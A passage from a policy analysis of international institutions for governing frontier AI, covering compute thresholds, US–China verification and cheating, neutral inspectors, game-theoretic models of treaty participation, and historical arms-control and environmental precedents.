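Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at once, but warned that new methods could weaken it. Better algorithms erode its limits as they would Belfield's threshold. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor *k* each year, an ability that took *C* operations in 2025 comes within the legal limit after

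log(*C* / 10²⁴) ÷ log(*k*) years.

Epoch AI estimates that *k* has been about three in the past. It may well be higher now that AI agents help with the research, so the table also shows a much faster rate.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a model like gpt-oss-120B is legal | Years until a 10²⁶ model of 2025 is legal |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Factor of 3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
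| Factor of 10 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

At the middle rate, a year of progress has moved the limit from well below DeepSeek-R1 to just below it. That is still some way from the frontier, so the limits have not failed yet, but the margin is shrinking quickly. At the fastest rate, both of the 2025 models would already be legal.

The council could respond by lowering the limits, as the draft allows. To cancel one year of progress at the middle rate, it would cut the 10²⁴ limit to about 3 × 10²³. But a lower limit is easier to break in secret, because about 130 chips could cross it in a month. The 16 chips that anyone may keep at home would reach it in eight months, instead of the roughly two years they need to reach the original limit. After a few such cuts, the council would also have to reduce the permitted number of chips, which would soon bring ordinary office equipment under regulation.

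A limit on compute therefore gains some years, and how many depends on whether the ban on research works. Inspectors can check that ban less well than any other part of the agreement. A halt also leaves in place whatever models exist on the day it begins, and those of December 2026 are much stronger than the ones Scher and colleagues had in mind. Each year that the halt is delayed makes it harder to check and less protective.

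### If one of the two cheats

The council would have plenty of ways to act against a small country. The draft provides first for export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then for sanctions and visa bans, and finally for states to "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". A coalition that controlled most of the world's chips could probably enforce this against nearly anyone outside it.

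An agreement between the United States and China could do little to punish either country for breaking it. If American officials found a secret data centre in western China, sanctions would hurt both economies, and an attack on the site would be an attack on a nuclear power. In practice, the penalty would be the end of the treaty, and China would know that if it were caught, American companies would start training AI models again.

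How well this deters cheating depends on how far ahead a cheater could get before being discovered. Barnard and colleagues relied on a similar balance in 1946 when they proposed spreading atomic plants among many countries. Chips would also stay where they are, and each government could take back its own chips within days. But the United States has several times as much compute as China, so an American restart would be much more powerful than a Chinese one. Beijing might reasonably see this as a hidden American advantage, just as Soviet diplomats saw one in the stages of Baruch's plan.

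Past arms control treaties offer some hope that rival powers can agree on inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah, and for 13 years both monitored what left the factories. Both sides accepted this because the size of a railway wagon revealed little about missile design. But such agreements can break down. The United States left that treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting the two countries' warheads.

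### Neutral states as inspectors

A third country could ease some of these difficulties by supplying inspectors. Chinese inspectors at a Taiwanese chip factory would be a provocation, but Swiss or Singaporean ones might not be. In an American data centre, a neutral inspector has less reason than a Chinese inspector to steal a model. Other governments are also more likely to believe a report of a violation if it comes from an inspector with nothing to gain.

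The Korean armistice shows how inspection by neutral countries can fail. In 1953 it set up a commission of four neutral nations to check that neither side brought in new weapons. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were Soviet allies. The inspectors disagreed along the same lines as the two sides, and the inspections at the ports ended in 1956. A state is neutral enough to inspect only if both sides would accept an unwelcome finding from it, which is unlikely when each side nominates countries friendly to it.

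Few countries could supply inspectors. They would have to understand AI hardware well enough to notice cheating, and most countries with such experts depend heavily on American chips, American protection or Chinese trade. Singapore has experience of joint testing but has also joined Pax Silica. Kenya has ties to both camps but no known experience of running the models in those tests. A team from several such countries would be more convincing than a team from any one of them. The states that signed the September call could start training people for it now, without anyone's permission.

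Better equipment would reduce the need for trust. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. The instruments took detailed measurements but showed only a green or red light. A comparable device for AI could analyse the traffic on a data centre's cables and report only whether it fitted the permitted uses. Neutral engineers could build the device, and both governments could take copies apart to look for hidden functions. The nuclear version was never used, partly because each side worried that the other might have tampered with it, and an AI device would raise the same worry.

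A neutral state could host parts of an agreement more easily than it could carry out inspections. The technical body could sit in Geneva or Vienna, and a neutral state could keep the registry of chips, pass on incident reports or host a monitored data centre for scientists from both countries. Its help would be limited, because the most important inspections would still take place on American and Chinese soil, where the two governments could turn anyone away.

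### The case for two parties

The main argument for a bilateral deal is that it would cover most of the world's AI compute with only two parties. By the estimates discussed earlier, the United States and China together have 82 to 90 per cent of it. Two governments can reach a compromise that would stall in talks among 193, and they can change it quickly when the technology changes. Each also has something the other wants, whereas most members of a universal body can offer the great powers little in return for restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and other countries joined afterwards.

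Other countries would object that they had no part in the agreement. Under the draft, a French company or an Indian university would face the same limits as everyone else, but Washington and Beijing could change the rules between themselves. The non-nuclear states at least negotiated for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand the danger, and suggest offering them security and access to AI for permitted uses, which would persuade some. They also mention sanctions for countries that hold back, but these are hard to reconcile with China's repeated insistence on every country's digital sovereignty.

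A more lasting worry is that the United States and China could dominate other countries together. Their council would decide when superintelligence had become safe enough to build, and they would be the best placed to build it. They might keep the ban on others longer than safety required, or agree to end it and divide the gains between themselves. Giving a few more countries seats on the council would help, as would a rule that the ban could end only if most members consented. The United States and China would give up real power by accepting such a rule, so other states would have to ask for it early, while the two still wanted their signatures.

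An agreement might also collapse if relations between the two countries worsened. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones because the Speaker of the House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. If Chinese officials regard the AI dialogue as part of the general relationship, as Geopolitechs argues they regarded the earlier one, they may suspend it for equally unrelated reasons. American officials could do the same over rare earths or a spying case. A lapse in the present dialogue would do little harm, but a lapse in the draft treaty could lead both countries to restart training at once, each suspecting that the other had been preparing for months.

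A bilateral deal can still be a good idea, because an agreement that covers most of the compute for five years would do more to govern frontier AI than a permanent one that covers little of it. But the risk of a quarrel between the two governments is a reason to give the agreement's daily work to people who would stay in place during one.

### A rival to a neutral institution, or its sponsor

The United States and Russia relied on an existing international institution to remove Syria's chemical weapons. In September 2013 their foreign ministers, whose governments supported opposite sides in the Syrian war, agreed on a plan within three days in Geneva. They gave the task to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which already had inspectors, laboratories and a treaty. By the following June it had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Syria had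 hidden part of its stock and later used sarin again, so the operation was incomplete. But neither great power could have carried it out alone, and they could delegate it only because the organisation already existed.

A deal on AI might follow the same course. The great powers would probably use their own inspectors for the most sensitive inspections, those of each other's leading laboratories, but they would have good reasons to hand the rest to an international body. Hundreds of data centres in other countries would need visits, and governments from Brazil to Indonesia would more readily admit international inspectors than American or Chinese ones. The technical body in the draft is an obvious choice for this work, although it would fail the test of neutrality on votes because it would answer to a council led by two states.

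The present dialogue could instead make a new international body less likely. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods are useful, and they let both governments say that they are dealing with the problem without restricting their companies. American officials who oppose new international bodies can point to the dialogue as proof that none is needed. China supports a larger role for the United Nations, but it gains standing from being the only country with which the United States discusses these matters as an equal.

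Middle powers can do little to influence which of these happens, except have something ready for the two governments to use. If the two governments want to compare test results but do not trust each other's laboratories, they could send the same model to a third country that both have worked with. The task would be small, and either government could withdraw at any time. It would also give a neutral institution its first work on frontier models at the request of both great powers.

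## Joining, leading and staying out compared

The table lists what the great powers chose in each case so far. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, is included as a great power in the older cases. The neutrality ratings are rough judgements based on the five tests of seat, money, votes, staff and access to secrets.

| Case | Great powers' choice | Function | Neutrality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
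| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States led, Soviet Union refused | Own and run dangerous nuclear work | Low in Soviet eyes | Never founded |
| CERN, 1954 | United States backed it, Soviet Union stayed out | Joint research | High | Leading laboratory in its field |
| IAEA, 1957 | Both superpowers joined | Inspect civilian nuclear material | Fairly high | Fewer nuclear states than feared, arsenals untouched |
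| Intelsat, 1964 | United States led, Soviet Union stayed out | Run satellites jointly | Low at first, higher from 1973 | Worked, and American control shrank |
| Mine ban, 1997 | All three stayed out | Ban a weapon | High | Members destroyed 55 million mines, five later left |
| Criminal court, 1998 | All three stayed out | Try individuals | High | Few convictions, little effect on powerful outsiders |
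| Nuclear ban, 2017 | All three stayed out | Ban a weapon | High | No member has warheads |
| Testing network, 2024 | United States founded it, then stepped back; China outside | Compare tests of AI models | Moderate | Three joint exercises, no powers |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | China backed both; United States voted against the panel's members but attended the dialogue | Assess science, host talks | High | One report and one meeting, nothing binding |
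| Pax Silica, 2025 | United States leads, China outside | Secure chips and minerals | Low | 24 signatories by June 2026, no safety duties |
| WAICO, 2026 | China leads, United States outside | Training, technology, standards | Low on seat, unknown on votes | 38 founding members, little on frontier safety |
| Call for a frontier AI institution, 2026 | Neither signed | Standards, verification, emergency meetings | Undecided | No draft treaty |
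| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Both take part | Share warnings and testing methods | Not a neutral body | No public sign yet that the channel works |

No great power in these cases let a body it didn't control limit a technology in which that power led. But governments consider what a body will do before they decide whether to join, so we can't tell from the table how much of the outcome depended on their decision and how much on the body's function. A body that inspected frontier developers might achieve little even if both great powers joined, and a panel of scientists can do good work without either.

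### The case for and against each choice

A great power that joins an institution gives up some freedom and gets its rival's restraint in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that joining may be the better choice even for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race. For example, if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as an equal deal, losing is worth nothing, and one race in five ends in a catastrophe, also worth nothing, then racing is worth 0.96 times as much as the deal (0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5). If the leader still hesitates, the country behind can offer concessions.

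The main risk to a state that joins is that it complies while its rival cheats, which would leave it worse off than if it had never signed.

Joining helps global safety because the rules then cover the places where the most dangerous work happens. But the other members may weaken the rules to get the great powers to join. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) shows how this happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Russia joined because its limit was far above what it emitted. Canada ratified the treaty, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its limit. An AI treaty on such terms would let the great powers say they had dealt with the problem while their companies carried on as before.

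Leading usually suits a state better than joining, because the leader can write rules its companies can accept and choose partners it trusts. Belfield adds that lenders might charge less interest to a project backed by several governments. The leader has to offer its partners something in return, such as chips or protection, and it may provoke the countries it leaves out.

A club can make the world safer by merging projects that would otherwise compete, but less safe by making the remaining rivals more hostile. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that includes both effects. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the less safety it chose, the likelier a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures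 how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's ability, its own included, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*.

With *μ* set at 1, the formula gives these results.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
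| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

If a club turned five teams into two without raising enmity above 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 per cent to zero. If it made the two remaining teams fully hostile, the chance would fall only to 50 per cent. A third laboratory founded by middle powers would raise the chance from 50 to 67 per cent among fully hostile rivals. These percentages show that a club's effect on the countries outside can cancel most of the good it does by merging projects, though they mean nothing as forecasts.

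A state that stays out can regulate its own developers whenever it likes and cannot end up obeying rules that others ignore. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can do so at home. A state outside the rules can also free-ride on the members' restraint, but staying out cannot secure restraint from its rival.

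One safety argument for staying out is that a country well ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without asking anyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time it would have. In the paper's illustrative model, the follower starts six months behind and at first owes 81 per cent of its progress to what spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A year could be very useful, but it is not long, and other countries would have to trust the leader to use it for safety.

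### An illustrative calculation

A small model helps to show how one country's choice affects another's. All its numbers are illustrative.

The United States has 75 per cent of the world's compute, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent multiplied by the share of compute outside the rules, and each party would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The other countries have already joined a neutral institution. If they followed its rules, the United States would lose 16 and China 5 through missed sales, exposed secrets and delay. The United States could instead lead a club with the other countries, where it would lose only 8 because it would write the rules.

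With no rules at all, each party expects to lose 20. Its net gain from any arrangement is therefore

20 − (20 × share of compute outside the rules) − its cost of following them.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe | US net gain | China's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay out | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| United States joins, China stays out | 3% | 1 | 17 |
| China joins, United States stays out | 15% | 5 | 0 |
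| Both join | 0% | 4 | 15 |
| United States leads a club, China stays out | 3% | 9 | 17 |
| The same, but China's share of the risk triples | 9% | 3 | 11 |

If we set the club aside, each great power does better by staying out, whatever the other does. If the United States joins, China gets 15 by joining too but 17 by staying out and free-riding. If China joins, the United States gets 4 by joining too but 5 by staying out. Both therefore stay out and gain 2 each, although both would gain more by joining together.

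Leading a club gives the United States its largest gain, 9, if China does not react. If China responds by racing harder or cutting safety, so that its share of the risk triples, the American gain drops to 3, less than from joining with China. The two options are equal when China's risk is about 2.7 times its original level, so an American official who prefers a club is betting that the risk will stay below that. Even if China does not react, a club is less safe for everyone than a treaty with both countries, because it leaves a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe that the treaty would remove.

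This assumes that rules remove all the risk from the compute they cover, which no real rules would do. Let *f* be the fraction they actually remove. The United States then gets 20*f* − 16 if both countries join, and 2*f* from other countries' restraint if both stay out. Joining is better only if 18*f* is more than 16, so the rules must remove more than about 89 per cent of the risk. For China the threshold is only about 28 per cent, because it gives up less by joining. With these numbers, China could sensibly support a moderately effective treaty that the United States would be right to refuse.

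The results are also very sensitive to the American cost. If it is below 15, the United States would gain by joining even if China stayed out. If it is above 18, the United States would be better off with both countries out than with both in. A government that wants the United States in an institution may achieve more by making inspections cheaper and less intrusive than by arguing about how likely a catastrophe is.

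### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats every chip as equally dangerous, though a careless developer with few chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with many. It also leaves out companies and assumes that members never cheat.

It also has no prize for winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes one. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mostly on how far apart the two are and on how bad each thinks losing control would be relative to the value of winning safely.

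If both states think losing control of AI would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level. There are two cases in between. In one, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would, so inspections could be enough to bring about a pause. In the other, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Inspections would only show the leader that the laggard was racing, so getting the laggard to pause would take a better offer or a credible penalty.

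Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, and that rising public and expert concern makes it more plausible. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's logic holds regardless, but most of its evidence of rising concern comes from open letters and polls, which are weak evidence of how Chinese or American leaders weigh the risk.

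The comparison also leaves out how long an agreement could last. Gan calculates this for a voluntary pause between two rivals that both keep adding chips. As chips accumulate, a country that resumed training in secret would reach the frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. To deter cheating, each side must then spend more on monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

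These figures depend on assumed values, and in Gan's model it is always possible that both countries race. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it is a problem for long pauses. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, roughly twice as long as Gan's cheaper monitoring would support. Limiting the number of new chips as well as their use should allow a pause to last longer.

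Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows the numbers. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about abilities usually makes a race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each can see how able the other is, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This gives an international body a reason to be careful about publishing rankings of who is ahead. Inspections could still help, because they would show whether a country was keeping its promises and so remove some of the pressure to race.

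### Free riding, and treaties that wait for both

Economists have studied free riding mainly in environmental treaties. No outside authority can force a state to stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can do little better than no treaty when many countries share the resource. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review the models that followed and report that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join.

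That is discouraging for the climate, but less so for frontier AI, where a treaty between the two great powers alone would cover most of the compute. Barrett adds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that two patient countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, whereas three or more may not be able to. But their cooperation depends on each being able to punish the other later, which might not be possible if one secret training run could give a decisive lead.

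The simplest answer to free riding is an entry-into-force condition, which makes a treaty binding only after certain states have ratified it. Suppose the neutral institution's rules bind the United States and China only once both have ratified. China can no longer get 17 by letting the United States restrain itself. It gets 15 if it ratifies and 2 if it refuses, so it ratifies. The United States gets 4 if it ratifies and 2 if it refuses, so it ratifies too. The threat behind the clause is believable because the United States would rather stay out (2) than join alone (1).

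But the clause does nothing about the club. If American officials think they can lead one without provoking China, they will compare 4 with 9 and let the treaty fail. Chinese officials who want the treaty therefore have some reason to signal that they would react strongly to a club, though doing so could start the race that everyone is trying to avoid.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, but that little is known about how well these clauses promote cooperation. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, explain why countries with an incentive to free-ride may still choose to bind themselves with such a clause. Barrett thinks Kyoto's clause did little to change anyone's behaviour.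 The treaty took effect even though the United States refused to ratify it, because the clause required ratification by countries with a certain share of emissions, not by any particular country.

The nuclear test ban has the opposite problem. The treaty has 178 ratifications, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but it cannot take effect because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states it requires. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, point out that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, so one of its most useful checks has been unavailable for thirty years.

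An AI treaty should therefore name very few states. The founders could also require ratification by states that together hold a certain share of the world's compute. On the model's figures, any threshold above 85 per cent would require both great powers to ratify, but the newer estimate gives China only about 10 per cent of compute, so the threshold would have to be above 90 per cent. Naming the two countries avoids an argument over how much compute each has.

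Once a treaty is in force, members also need a way to keep one another in it. Barrett's favourite example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and banned trade in them between members and outsiders. As of 2008, members had never had to impose the ban, because the threat alone persuaded countries to join. Outsiders believed the threat because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without the trade ban, production of the chemicals would have moved abroad.

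Great powers also respond to such threats. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit, targeting Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect. A large group of countries could similarly threaten to keep uncertified AI models out of its markets, but doing so would take away tools that many of its own businesses rely on. Barrett observes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the most benefit, because countries are strongly tempted to cheat, and penalties heavy enough to deter them also hurt the countries that impose them.

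Rewards can also help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion by Dennis and others that even leading states might agree to share the benefits of AI, because this could increase their share of the world market. Access to many countries' markets on common terms might partly make up for what the United States would lose by following neutral rules.

### Do treaties change what states do?

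In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises it for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm.

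For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. According to an interview in Nautilus, treaties among fewer than about five countries seem to have more effect than those with hundreds, perhaps because the members already agree or feel more accountable.

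This seems to count against most AI proposals, which rely on openness and inspection with little mention of penalties, but two limits weaken the review as evidence about AI. It covers only treaties with more than two members, so it leaves out the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow, the nearest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. Its finding on oversight may also not apply well to inspections inside data centres, since many treaties leave oversight to committees that read governments' own reports.

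Some treaties' effects are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can compare countries before and after they sign a treaty on child labour, but nobody can observe how many nuclear states there would have been without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finding no measurable effect can mean that a treaty failed, or that it prevented something researchers could not count. The result for small forums may partly reflect the problems that small groups choose to tackle.

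The review's result on timing is more useful to the founders of an AI institution. Studies found larger effects right after countries signed a treaty than after it was ratified or took effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. If so, talks on an AI treaty could do some good even if the treaty took years to ratify. Governments could also get credit for signing and then have less reason to do more.

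### One body or several

People who want international institutions for AI disagree about whether there should be one or many. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) defines a centralised arrangement as one in which a single umbrella body has authority over an issue. The alternative is a "regime complex", a network of three or more international regimes on the same subject. AI already has something like a regime complex, with a UN panel, a testing network, WAICO and Pax Silica.

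Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, think it is unavoidable, and partly desirable, that several overlapping institutions will govern AI. Assessing science, setting standards, sharing benefits and keeping the peace are different tasks, and each may need an institution with different members. A group of countries can also make progress on one task without waiting for a treaty on all of them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, think it is too early for a single body. They compare a good system to the internet, where traffic takes another route when one connection fails.

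Barrett would also have preferred to split Kyoto into linked agreements, each with its own means of enforcement. He argues that because Kyoto put all greenhouse gases and all parts of the economy into one treaty, its enforcement was only as strong as its weakest part. His approach suits AI fairly well. Research is much harder to check than chips, so a single treaty covering both could fail on research while its controls on chips were working.

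The disadvantages Klein and Patrick warn of are gaps, duplicated work and "forum shopping", in which governments take each question to the body most likely to give the answer they want. A dissatisfied great power can also found a rival body. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, worry about fragmentation between Western and Chinese standards and about "hollowness", meaning new UN bodies with too little money to achieve anything. More bodies would make hollowness more likely, because the same few experts and budgets would have to serve them all.

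The comparison with the internet helps settle part of this dispute. If a research finding or a warning has several routes, blocking one does not stop it. Research, standards and technical help can therefore come from several bodies, even competing ones. But a developer facing a limit on dangerous training would also look for another route, so a limit on the largest training runs needs one set of rules, one count of chips and one place to report a violation.

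That one body does not need many members. Kerry and colleagues say that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without them. The same is probably true of limits on frontier training. Other countries could run the remaining bodies in the meantime, as long as they agreed on what counts as a dangerous ability, so that each body could interpret the others' results.

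### Whether only a crisis will move the great powers

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better design can persuade either great power at present. They point to the American preference for regulating at home and argue that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training methods. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or a system that escapes control, makes inaction unacceptable.

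There are good precedents for crises prompting governments to act. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 led to a convention on early warning within five months. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, several governments strengthened their cyber agencies. The pandemic is a cautionary case, because it frightened every government and the response was still disjointed.

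But a study of crises that led to reform cannot show how often crises lead to nothing, or to something worse. Hiroshima was a terrifying demonstration of a new technology, yet Stalin responded by building his own bomb, and the Baruch Plan failed the year after the bombing. If an AI system caused a disaster that also showed how powerful it was, some governments would want to ban it and others would want to own it. If the disaster seemed to come from a rival, a government could retaliate before anyone had established the cause.

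Not every agreement has needed a disaster. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in peacetime, and they agreed the Montreal Protocol in response to scientific warnings, when cheap substitutes for the chemicals were feasible. The United States and China opened their AI dialogue in 2026 after several worrying incidents but no catastrophe. That dialogue has not produced any limit on training, so the claim that only a crisis will bring binding limits still stands.

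In the illustrative model, a moderate crisis might give the United States a reason to act, but through a club it leads rather than a neutral institution. If a shock made American officials rate the harm of a catastrophe at 107 instead of 100, joining would become better than staying out even without China. Leading a club would still be better than joining with China until the figure passed 267, unless officials expected China to respond by taking more risks.

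Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly, giving safety institutes formal emergency powers, and agreeing in advance on what would count as unacceptable. These preparations are sensible whether or not it takes a crisis to produce an agreement. The Chernobyl convention took only five months partly because an agency already existed to draft it and receive the warnings. An uncontrolled AI system might leave governments far less time, and the worst kinds of accident could leave them no later chance to act. This is a strong reason to seek the great powers' agreement before a crisis, even if the chance of getting it is small.
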